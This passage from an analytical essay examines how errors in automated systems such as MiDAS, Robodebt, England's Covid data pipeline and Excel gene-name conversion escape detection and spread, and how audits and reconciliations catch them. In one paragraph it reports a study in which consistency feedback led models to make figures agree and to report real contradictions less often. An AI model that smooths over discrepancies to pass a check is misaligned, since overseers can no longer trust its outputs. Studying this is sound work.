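According to the plaintiffs, the process did not meet most of the requirements for a complaint. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The agency sent some letters to old addresses and never sent others. The notices didn't explain what the finding was based on. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline, when staff told them it was too late. Michigan Building Trades' *News Briefs* (2016) reports that a state audit found the agency left 89% of phone calls unanswered during two sample weeks.

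Even a person who reported an error on time could wait months for a correction. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The website forwarded the case to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, the agency seized his tax refund. It declared its finding void on 30 September, almost ten months after issuing it, and returned the money.

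His complaint corrected one case. The agency treated each protest as a dispute about one person's benefits, so it did not treat thousands of them as a report of a faulty program. The total was a visible warning. *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016) reports that the backlog of all unemployment appeals, not only those about fraud, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. A separate federal lawsuit eventually led to a settlement in which the state suspended collection under the automated system, and Michigan passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

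Correction took much longer than the fault had lasted. In December 2016, *State review* (2016), from the public broadcaster Michigan Public, reported that a first, partial review had found 93% of the findings wrong. A full review followed in August 2017. *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019) reports that nearly 40,000 people had received refunds totalling more than $20.8 million by February 2019, but about 500 had yet to claim theirs. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a $20 million settlement for the wider damage to about 3,000 people won approval only in January 2024. That was more than ten years after MiDAS made its first findings.

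Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made nearly the same mistake on a larger scale. It averaged people's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment when the average didn't match what they had reported. Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, which could require payslips from a job several years earlier. Debts based only on averaged income had no legal basis because the average couldn't prove that anyone owed money, though some of those people may have been overpaid. In 2020, the government agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

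Robodebt's victims complained to the press, politicians and tribunals, and some of them won. From March 2017, tribunal rulings held that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed these rulings nor changed the method, and the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after the first ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't rely on them. In 2023, a royal commission found that officials had also received legal warnings before the scheme began.

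### What appeals reveal about the other cases

If most people who appeal a decision win, the decisions that nobody appealed probably contain many errors too, but appeals can't show how many. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 adverse decisions, 50 people appeal and 40 win. The other 950 decisions would contain 760 errors if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, and 95 if only 10% were wrong.

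The people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who knows the agency is wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who suspects it is right, which makes the reversal rate too high as an estimate of the error rate among people who don't appeal. But some people with excellent cases may never appeal because they never received the letter, can't read it or can't afford to miss a day's work, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

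Michigan is a rare example where it is known whether the people affected reported the errors, because the state later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. The figures come from the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except for the total number of reversals, which comes from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) by SBAM, a small-business association.

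| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the program alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |
| Resolved through an appeal | 4,955 | not part of the review |

About 7% of the cases were appealed. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that judges had upheld the fraud finding in 8% of appeals. If the findings in the other cases had also been wrong 92% of the time, there would have been about 57,800 wrong findings, nearly a third more than the review found. People who appealed had stronger cases on average, but those who didn't appeal still had very strong ones.

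If 92% of the 4,955 appeals succeeded, they corrected about 4,560 wrong findings, while another 43,928 remained until the review. Appeals therefore caught roughly 9% of the errors, even though each person affected was accused of fraud and could lose thousands of dollars.

The estimate depends on what counts as an error. The state says most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. In those cases the fraud accusation was wrong, but some of the debt may have been real. The auditor's 8% may also come from a somewhat different set of cases, and judges at hearings often heard facts that the agency didn't have. None of this would bring the detection rate close to the level the fifth premise requires.

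A person had reviewed each of the investigators' findings, or was at least supposed to, and the state still reversed 44% of them. The lower rate may be partly due to which cases the program referred, so it doesn't measure how many errors the investigators caught.

### Errors that nobody has a reason to report

People challenge errors that leave them worse off, but they are less likely to challenge an overpayment, and some may not realise they have received one. The Michigan agency later made errors of this kind when it adopted eligibility guidelines it had no authority to use. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the state paid claims to more than 347,000 people whom it later judged ineligible. According to WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*, the US Department of Labor and the agency's own staff pointed out the problems. The improper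 payments continued for months after the federal warning. These errors came from a policy, not from software, but a program that wrongly approved claims would produce equally few complaints.

The recruits on ICE's short course were in a similar position. An organisation that judges its software by complaints will therefore misjudge which errors it makes. If a model wrongly rejects 50 applicants and wrongly accepts 50, nearly all the complaints will be about rejections. Staff who respond by making the model more lenient may reduce complaints while increasing the total number of errors.

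An error that leaves someone out can be just as hard for them to notice. NHS England found that 5,261 people had not been invited to one or more cancer or aneurysm screenings because their registrations at doctors' practices were incomplete and the missing details never reached the screening system, according to NHS North East London's *Action Required* (2025). The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patient screening invitations* (2025) says the patients weren't told of the error and could use other NHS services as normal, so nothing else would have alerted them. Breast screening is only every three years, so a woman who hasn't received an invitation may think she isn't due yet.

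Digital Health News' *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* reports that the error came to light in 2024, after a small number of patients told their doctors that they hadn't been invited. This is good evidence for the defence that errors come in patterns. If each of 5,261 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁶¹, or 99.5%. The important difference from Michigan, where about 5,000 appeals did less to expose the cause than these few reports did, is that NHS England searched for other people with the same problem.

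Sometimes even that one-in-a-thousand chance is missing, because the people affected don't know about the error. Digital Health News' *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* describes patients whose records wrongly showed that they had received a vaccine, so the system would not invite them again. They would know that they hadn't had the injection, but not that their record was wrong. In 2020, a spreadsheet failure kept positive Covid cases from England's contact tracers. The people whom those patients had exposed couldn't complain that nobody had called, because they didn't know they should have been called.

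At the invoice company, the head of an overcharged department will complain only about sums large enough to stand out in a monthly total. Even then, the accounts team will look up the invoice in the ledger and find it under "equipment", where the model put it. The complaint will look mistaken unless someone opens the original bill.

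## How far errors spread and what stays wrong afterwards

Suppose someone at the invoice company opens the original bill and sees that it is for a repair. The argument's sixth premise is that someone discovers such an error before it does serious harm and then corrects every copy of it. But staff may find an error within days and still be too late to prevent serious harm, or they may correct the entry they found while copies of it stay in use elsewhere.

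### A simple model of spread

A rough estimate of how far an error has spread by the time of its discovery multiplies three numbers:

wrong entries downstream = errors per day × detection delay in days × number of places that reuse each record

The invoice model makes 20 errors a day, and a three-sigma chart takes an average of 44 working days to reveal them. Suppose three other places reuse each ledger entry: the departments' budget reports, the tax department's list of assets and the forecast for next year. By the time the chart revealed the errors, those three places would contain 20 × 44 × 3 = 2,640 wrong entries, on top of the 880 in the ledger. A CUSUM chart, which needs about ten days, would reduce the 2,640 to about 630.

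The model leaves out several factors that affect the count. Places that reuse a record often pass it on. If each of the three places feeds two more, nine places hold the error and the count rises to 7,920. New errors also keep appearing after the discovery until someone finds and stops the cause. But a budget report may only add the entries up, so hundreds of wrong entries become one wrong total. That leaves less to correct, but nobody can tell from the total which entries were wrong.

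The model's biggest omission is what people do with the wrong figures. If the equipment budget looks overspent, a manager may cancel the purchase of a machine the company needs, and correcting the ledger three months later won't bring back the lost production. One such decision could easily matter more than the other 2,639 entries. The model also assumes that each error does its damage once, but some harm grows by itself, as an infection does.

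### The missing Covid cases of 2020

In autumn 2020, England's contact tracers phoned people who had tested positive for Covid, asked who they had recently met, and told those contacts to isolate. The tracers got their list of cases from Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency. Commercial laboratories sent PHE their results as plain text files. An automatic process copied the results into Excel templates and uploaded them to a central system, which supplied data to both the tracers and the government's dashboards.

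According to *Excel* (2020), a BBC News article, PHE's developers had chosen XLS, a 1987 file format that holds about 65,000 rows. Its 2007 replacement holds more than a million. Each test result took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process left off the rest.

Baroness Harding, the head of NHS Test and Trace, gave a slightly different explanation in an October 2020 letter on the UK Parliament website. She denied that the old format was the cause and wrote that some Excel files hadn't uploaded because they exceeded their size limit. Either way, the process had worked while there were few tests but failed when there were more, dropping 15,841 positive cases in about eight days.

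Hardly anyone outside PHE could have noticed. The patients received their results as usual, and their contacts weren't expecting a call. The national total was too low by roughly a fifth, but that is hard to see when case numbers change every day. The gap didn't show on the dashboards either, because they used the same incomplete data as the contact tracers. A program that compared case counts in the laboratories' files with those in the central system would have found the problem on the first day.

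PHE discovered the failure on the night of Friday 2 October. Neither Harding's letter nor Health Secretary Matt Hancock's statement to Parliament, *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* (2020), explains what prompted the discovery. By 1 a.m. on Saturday, PHE had passed all the missing cases to the tracers. On Monday, Hancock told Parliament that tracers had contacted 51% of these people. A week later, Harding put the figure at 79%, leaving about 3,300 people unreached. PHE also began splitting large files so that none would hit the limit.

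This was much quicker than the 40 days it took to stop testing at the Wolverhampton laboratory a year later. Three-quarters of the missing cases had been due to reach the tracers only in the last three days. But a warning to a contact loses its value within days, because the contact may already be infecting others. The government's scientific advisers had recommended asking contacts to isolate within 72 hours of a positive result.

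Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, measured how late the warnings were. For the missing cases, tracers typically finished with a contact six days after the infected person's test, compared with three days for other cases at the time. They also completed tracing for 51% of the contacts, compared with 58% for other cases. PHE found the fault within eight days and restored the data within hours, but this was still too late to protect many of the contacts.

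### Two very different estimates of the harm

How much damage the delay did is disputed. The failure had, by chance, hit some parts of England harder than others, and Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber (2021) used this variation in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*. They estimated the number of late cases in each area by comparing the counts published just before the discovery with the complete counts published in November. Then they compared areas where the epidemic had followed a similar course until late September. If infections then rose faster in the areas with more late cases per resident, the difference is an estimate of the effect of late tracing.

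The totals that newspapers quoted come from their working paper of November 2020. Its most conservative estimates were more than 125,000 additional infections (about eight for every late case) and more than 1,500 additional deaths. The abstract of the version published in 2021 gives percentages instead. Cases that the tracers handled properly were associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks than cases they initially missed. These percentages compare two groups of cases, so they don't mean that the failure caused 63% of England's infections that autumn.

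Findlater and colleagues had the individual records of the people involved, which the economists lacked. They compared the contacts of about 15,300 delayed cases with the contacts of about 43,700 other cases from the same days. The delay was most likely to harm the contacts' own contacts, since a contact who hasn't been warned carries on meeting others. Among those who lived in a different household, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other group. But most of the recorded contacts lived together, and the delay made no such difference among them. Overall, the researchers found no evidence of a difference in infections, hospital admissions or deaths.

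The two studies' figures are very far apart. The higher infection rates outside the household amount to only about 90 extra infections among the roughly 11,300 recorded contacts and contacts' contacts. Even if each of these had led to ten more within six weeks, the total would be about 1,000. For the total to reach 125,000, nearly all of the additional infections would have to stem from people whom no patient had named to the tracers.

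Contact tracing probably missed some infections, because people can't name strangers they sat next to on a bus, and a single crowded event can infect dozens. The comparison may also understate the harm. Fetzer and Graeber found that tracing got worse in the areas with the most late cases, perhaps because the backlog overloaded the tracers. If that slowed tracing everywhere, the failure harmed the comparison group too.

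There are also reasons to think the regional estimate is too high. Infections were already rising in England, faster in some regions than in others, so the estimate may include some growth that the failure didn't cause, even though the researchers tried to match similar areas. They also had to infer from test dates which cases were late, whereas Findlater and colleagues had the actual list.

Later reviews haven't settled the matter. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rate the study of individual records as high quality but consider the British evidence on contact tracing too weak for a firm conclusion. They omit the regional study. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* (2026) reports the results of both studies without favouring either. The delay very likely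 caused some infections, and the working paper's totals are probably too high, but the evidence doesn't support any particular number in between.

That uncertainty is itself a problem. This was a national failure with a known cause, known dates and a complete list of the missing cases, yet two careful studies produced estimates of its effect that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. So a company that finds 880 misfiled invoices is unlikely to work out which decisions they changed.

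### Gene names that turned into dates

The missing Covid cases were easy to restore because the laboratories' own files were complete. Errors in published data often last much longer, even when they are well known and easy to spot.

Biologists give genes short names, some of which look like dates. By default, Excel changes the gene name SEPT2 to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar" without a warning. Researchers first described the problem in 2004. Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the Excel files that accompany papers in 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704 (19.6%) contained such errors. The rate was 13.8% in *BMC Bioinformatics*, the journal that had published the original warning.

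Other researchers reuse these files. Ziemann and colleagues also searched the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public database from which biologists download data for new studies, and found errors in 228 of its 574 Excel files with gene lists. Some errors were in the first few lines of a file, visible to anyone who opened it. Sorting the column would reveal the rest by moving the dates to the top.

The 2016 paper received a lot of attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected to find fewer errors in later work. They found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with gene lists, or 30.9%. That rate is about half again as high as the 2016 paper's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the later study searched a much wider range of journals and its program detected a kind of error that the earlier one had missed, in which a gene name becomes a plain number.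 Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so if it converts SEPT2 to 2 September 2016 and someone then changes the column's format, the gene name ends up as 42615, which doesn't look like a date.

Five-digit numbers of this kind made up 15.7% of the affected files in a sample. Without them, the rate would have been about 26% (30.9 × 0.843), so they account for less than half of the difference between the two studies. The choice of journals presumably explains much of the rest. Comparing years within the 2021 study is more reliable because the method stayed the same. The share of papers with errors was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, so the publicity had made no visible difference.

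Warnings to users had failed, so in 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that SEPT1 would become SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 would become MARCHF1, which Excel doesn't convert to dates. This prevents new errors when researchers use the new names, but it doesn't fix files already in circulation. It also doesn't cover most other species, and Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 names across 104 groups of organisms that Excel still converted. Finally, the committee chose the new names with English in mind, although Excel also recognizes month names in other languages. AGO2 became 2 August in a few files, probably on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and a Finnish setting apparently turned TAMM41 into January 1941.

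In 2023, Microsoft added settings to Excel that let users switch off such conversions, and an option to warn them when a text file they open contains any. The warning is the more interesting change because it makes a silent error visible as it happens. But the conversions stayed on by default, so the users most at risk are those who don't know about the problem.

Switching to other software wasn't a dependable solution either. In 2016, Google Sheets left gene names intact, while LibreOffice, a free office program, converted them. By 2021, Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice didn't. Anyone who had followed the 2016 advice to use Google Sheets and never checked again would have started to produce these errors.

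Some scientists have argued that a few lost gene names rarely affect a paper's conclusions, and they may be right. The case still counts against the second half of the premise, because thousands of experts knew about the error, a check took seconds, and the rate didn't fall in the 16 years after the first warning.

### When AI output becomes input

AI output spreads as gene lists do, because somebody reuses it. How hard it is to undo depends on where it goes.

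The simplest place for an error to end up is a record. Once saved in a database, an AI-written entry usually looks like any other. The London patient's false diabetes diagnosis, for example, spread from his medical record to a screening service. The doctor's practice can easily correct its own record, but someone also has to tell the screening service.

Search indexes are harder to clean. Many companies let employees ask a language model questions about internal documents. Software searches an index of those documents for the passages that seem most relevant, and the model bases its answer on them. Suppose one of the documents is an AI-written summary with a wrong figure. The model repeats the figure, and the employee pastes the answer into a report, which the software then adds to the index. The next search finds the figure in two documents, which look like independent sources even though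 the report's figure came from the summary. Deleting the summary no longer removes the error, because the report still contains it.

Some AI agents write notes to use in later sessions, which can turn a single error into a rule. A misfiled pump repair is one wrong entry, but if the invoice model also notes that "this supplier sells equipment", it may misfile every later bill from that supplier. In the spread model, this would increase the number of errors per day. Similarly, the misplaced note that silenced the personal assistant in Wu's study spoiled every later answer.

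Training data is the hardest to repair. Suppose the invoice company trains a cheaper model on last year's ledger, in which 5,000 of the 500,000 entries are wrong. Wrong entries scattered at random will probably do little harm, but if most of them are pump repairs filed under "equipment", the new model will learn to file pump repairs there. Comparing the old model with the new one won't expose the error, because both make it. If the company tests the new model against the old ledger, the test will mark a correctly filed pump repair as a mistake.

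### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in scientific papers and shows how an error can travel through several of these stages. No such technique exists, though the name resembles scanning electron microscopy, which is common in laboratories.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns in the 1950s, and when they were later digitised, the software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

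To find out whether language models had picked up the phrase, the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy". In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained it. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. From what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use.

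This is a rare measurement of an old data error inside later models, but it covers only one phrase and models that are no longer current. It doesn't prove that the models then put the phrase into new papers. The phrase did become more common in the 2020s, which fits that explanation, but authors could also have mistranslated the Farsi again or copied it from earlier papers. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about faulty research, reports that most of the articles found in an early search had authors from Iran. Scientific fraud investigators treat the phrase as a sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers.

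Corrections have been slow. A Russian chemist pointed out the phrase on a discussion site for scientists in November 2022. By February 2025, a search found it in nearly two dozen articles. Publishers had retracted one, after an investigation that found several other problems, and corrected another. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, defended the wording in a third. The editor said the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

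Removing the phrase from AI models is harder still. A developer could delete every web page that contains it before training the next model, but this would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Models already in use would keep the phrase. Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes, and most developers don't publish exactly what they train on, so outsiders can't check which models are affected.

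Even so, this is about as easy as such a search gets. The phrase is unique and has no correct use, so every paper that presents it as a technique is wrong. Nobody can search the invoice ledger that way, because a repair misfiled as "equipment" has the same label as thousands of correct entries.

### Why repair needs a record of origin

A wrong value often doesn't contain enough information for someone to correct it. For example, Excel turned the names of two different genes, MARCH1 and MARC1, into "1-Mar", so someone who sees only the date can't tell which gene it was.

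Readers could still work out the original gene names in 821 of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, because those files also gave a database number or the gene's position in the genome. The other 166 files (17%) gave neither. In one file from the later study, the gene names had become dates in February, August and November, and readers could tell only from the other columns that they were MARCH, SEPT and DEC genes.

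A database number in the next column is a simple record of origin, which engineers call provenance or lineage. A good record for an entry in the invoice ledger would identify the original invoice, the version of the model that read it, the date, anyone who later changed the entry, and the reports and systems that used it.

Detailed records can reduce the work of finding errors. Suppose the company finds the pump repair at the end of the year, 44 working days after the model began to misfile 20 invoices a day under "equipment". Without a record of when or why the errors began, staff would have to check all of the year's equipment entries, about 50,900. If each entry records the model's version and the errors began with an update, staff need to check only the 9,680 entries made since then (220 a day for 44 days). If the records also show that all the errors come from one supplier's new invoice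 layout, staff need to check only about 1,100 entries, of which 880 are wrong. At a minute per entry, that would take about 18 hours, compared with 848 for the whole year's entries.

Checking should also be more accurate in the smaller pile, because errors are common there. About 80% of its entries are wrong, compared with fewer than 2% of the entries for the full year.

To repair the errors, the accounts team needs a record that identifies the wrong entries and links each entry to the budget reports, tax files and forecasts that used it. Those links are the part that most often breaks. Software can store a few extra fields for 500,000 entries a year at almost no cost, but the link is lost when someone copies a total into an email or a slide. A finance director who reads "equipment: £4.1 million" in a presentation can't see which entries are in the sum, and the accounts team doesn't know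 that the presentation exists.

An error is even harder to undo once a model has been trained on it. Developers should keep a list of every document in the training data, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a given error was included. But deleting a wrong ledger entry from that list doesn't remove its influence from the model, because training uses millions of documents to adjust the same parameters. The reliable remedy is to correct the data and retrain, which is feasible for a small invoice classifier but extremely expensive for a large language model.

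## Conditions under which errors are caught

The best evidence that later steps catch errors comes from processes designed to catch them. Panko reports in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) that programs typically have errors in 2% to 5% of their lines before testing and in 0.1% to 0.3% after several rounds. At the midpoints of those ranges, testing removes about 94% of the errors. Accountants, payroll offices and clinical trials have their own methods, some of them centuries old. These methods compare an output with a reference and catch the errors that make the two differ, so they don't depend on a reviewer noticing that the output looks odd.

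### Control totals and double-entry bookkeeping

Suppose the invoice company's post room counts the day's invoices and adds up their amounts before the model reads them. It counts 2,000 invoices worth £1,640,000. In the evening, a program compares these control totals with the ledger. The ledger has 1,999 new entries worth £1,638,600, so an invoice for £1,400 is missing. Accountants call this comparison a reconciliation. It also catches invoices that someone entered twice and amounts that the model misread.

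A pump repair misfiled under "equipment" changes neither total, and an amount that is £100 too high cancels out one that is £100 too low. The post room's figures are useful only because they don't come from the model. If a program produced them by adding up the amounts the model had extracted, a misread amount would be in both totals.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends comparing data before and after each step in which an AI system transforms it. (COSO is a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives.) In one of its examples, a delivery company changed the format of its data, and fuel surcharges silently disappeared from a customer's cost reports. The customer then set up a nightly check for missing fields.

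Double-entry bookkeeping builds a check into every transaction. The bookkeeper records each amount twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. For a pump repair of £1,400, the company debits "repairs" and credits the account that shows what it owes the supplier. If a clerk writes £1,400 on one side and £1,100 on the other, the totals differ by £300. The books still balance if the clerk debits "equipment" by mistake, writes £1,100 on both sides or forgets the invoice. Accounting software usually copies one amount to both sides, which prevents a mismatch but makes balanced books weaker evidence that the amount is right.

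In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of consistency check helps an AI. Models received invoices, bank statements and contracts for an invented business and had to write the journal entries and a balance sheet. A program then calculated the balance sheet that followed from the model's own entries and listed where the model's balance sheet differed. With one chance to revise, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the balance sheet right 30 to 33 percentage points more often.

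The check couldn't detect entries that were consistent but had the wrong supporting documents. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. The feedback also made some models worse at reporting deliberate contradictions in the bundles, such as an invoice whose lines didn't add up to its total. After the feedback, Claude Haiku reported these contradictions 52 percentage points less often and Qwen 17 points less often. Gemini's drop of 13 points could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the list of differences pushed the models towards making the figures agree.

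### Doing the work twice

Clinical trials have long used double data entry. Two people type the same paper form separately, a program lists the values on which they differ, and a third person decides which value is correct. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008 and found average error rates of 0.14% for double entry and 0.29% for single entry, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

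The error rate was 6.57% for medical record abstraction, in which someone reads a patient's file and picks out the values a study needs. A second typist can't correct those errors, because both typists copy from the form the abstractor filled in.

*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes double entry at four sites, which found about 46,000 mismatches in 5.5 million values. Supervisors resolved them, and the paper gives a final error rate of 0%, but that rate covers only mismatches between the two entries. If both typists read a badly written 7 as a 1, the values match and nobody rechecks the form.

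Parallel running applies the same idea to a whole system. An organisation runs the old and new systems on the same input for a while and investigates any differences in the results. Canada's government did this in 2024 when it moved Phoenix, which pays more than 400,000 of its employees, to a new database. The government had reason to be careful. Before Phoenix went into service in 2016, executives had cancelled a pilot meant to assess whether it was ready, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*.

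Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation* describes a trial that ran the payroll on two databases. Staff found three coding errors during the trial. At the end, net pay agreed to within three cents on 99.95% of cheques and differed by more on the other 234. Staff also found a fault in both databases, but comparing them was a poor way to find it because both gave similar results.

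Some summary totals let an overpayment to one employee cancel out an underpayment to another, although managers replied that they had also compared employees one by one. A bigger gap came at the end, when budget and schedule kept the team from producing detailed files for the last four stages of the corrected version it recommended for live use. The department's auditors could therefore give no assurance about that version, and it was impossible to return to the old database.

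Running two systems at once is expensive. Canada is replacing its Phoenix pay system, and in January 2026 it shortened the changeover by about three years, partly to limit the cost and complexity of operating both systems (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026).

The best time for a parallel run at the invoice company is while the clerks still file invoices themselves. Their categories provide a second record of every entry, and someone can check the original invoice wherever the model's category differs from the clerk's. That record ends once the clerks move to other work, so it won't reveal errors that start when a supplier changes its invoice layout six months later.

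### Tests with known answers

An executable test runs a program on an input for which someone knows the right output. The company can repeat it with little effort after every change, and it is very good at detecting when a change has broken something that used to work. Writing the tests takes more work. Panko's *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (2006) cites a survey of 84 software projects in which testing took 27% to 34% of project time.

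Checking software's output against right answers requires a source of those answers, which testers call an oracle. Panko considers the lack of an oracle probably the most serious problem in testing spreadsheets this way, because often nobody had calculated the result before the spreadsheet existed. This is usually less of a problem for backend automation, because people did the work before it was automated and left records to test against, such as old invoices whose categories an accountant can confirm.

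The tests can reveal errors only in the kinds of case that the test set includes. In another of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes, and a test set of clean PDFs would not have revealed that weakness. Similarly, the invoice model can pass every test and still misfile every bill in a layout the set doesn't include.

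### Auditing a random sample

A random audit can find errors that nobody predicted. The auditor picks entries at random, opens the original bill for each, and chooses a category without looking at the model's answer.

Checking against a separate source can expose errors that rereading won't. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's signature. The opposing lawyers compared them with an independent transcript they had obtained and found 39 discrepancies.

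If a share *p* of the entries is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* entries contains no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries in a ledger are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. So if an auditor checks 300 entries and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). For a sample of *n* entries with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, and it hardly depends on the size of the ledger.

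| Entries audited, none wrong | Error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who recognises only 60% of errors would need 500 clean entries to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. An auditor who samples ledger entries also can't find invoices that never reached the ledger. To catch those, the auditor has to draw the sample from the post room's list.

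A good overall result can hide a high error rate in one category. If the 300 entries are spread evenly over 30 cost categories, each has only ten, which at best supports the claim that the category's error rate is below 26%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The paper's auditing method uses the errors found so far to draw more records from the categories where errors are more common. It needed fewer records than any other method in the comparison, except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

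COSO recommends sending an AI's low-confidence extractions to a person. This is a sensible way to correct errors, but it is a poor way to measure them because models can be confident when they are wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that all eight models they tested on questions with images were overconfident on average, by as much as 60 percentage points. Auditors who checked only these models' low-confidence answers would miss many errors.

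Checking only hard cases can also make a system look worse than it is. In one condition in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic grader's positive verdicts were right 67% of the time on 81 hard cases, but 96% (23 out of 24) in a representative sample.

Choi and colleagues instead sorted answers by confidence and drew a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size. They tried this on test questions with known answers, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. With a sample of 200 answers, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically within about 2.5 percentage points of the true 80.5%. A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so the sorting helped only slightly.

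An audit can change a result considerably. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an automated pipeline to count legally regulated kinds of data in 19,405 research papers. A human reviewer who couldn't see the AI's labels checked 1,000 of the papers. The researchers then multiplied the main counts by 0.415, a correction they describe as conservative. Without the audit, they would have published figures about 2.4 times as high.

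### Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments. Suppose an accountant secretly changes the categories of 50 entries and keeps a list, and the clerk finds 30 of them. The clerk's estimated detection rate is 60%. If the clerk also finds 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total (12 ÷ 0.6), so about eight remain. With so few planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be between 46% and 74%, which would put the total between 16 and 26.

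The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. In Anderson's spreadsheet, people found 58% of one kind of error and 6% of another. An accountant who plants obvious errors, such as restaurant bills under "legal fees", won't learn how many misfiled pump repairs the clerk misses. The accountant also has to change all 50 entries back afterward.

Capture-recapture doesn't require planted errors. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have a mark. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain how to apply it to two reviewers who check the same material separately. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

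*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, including 18 of Anna's. Ben found 60% of Anna's errors. If he also found 60% of all errors, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so four remain. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the errors can be in one document or spread over many invoices.

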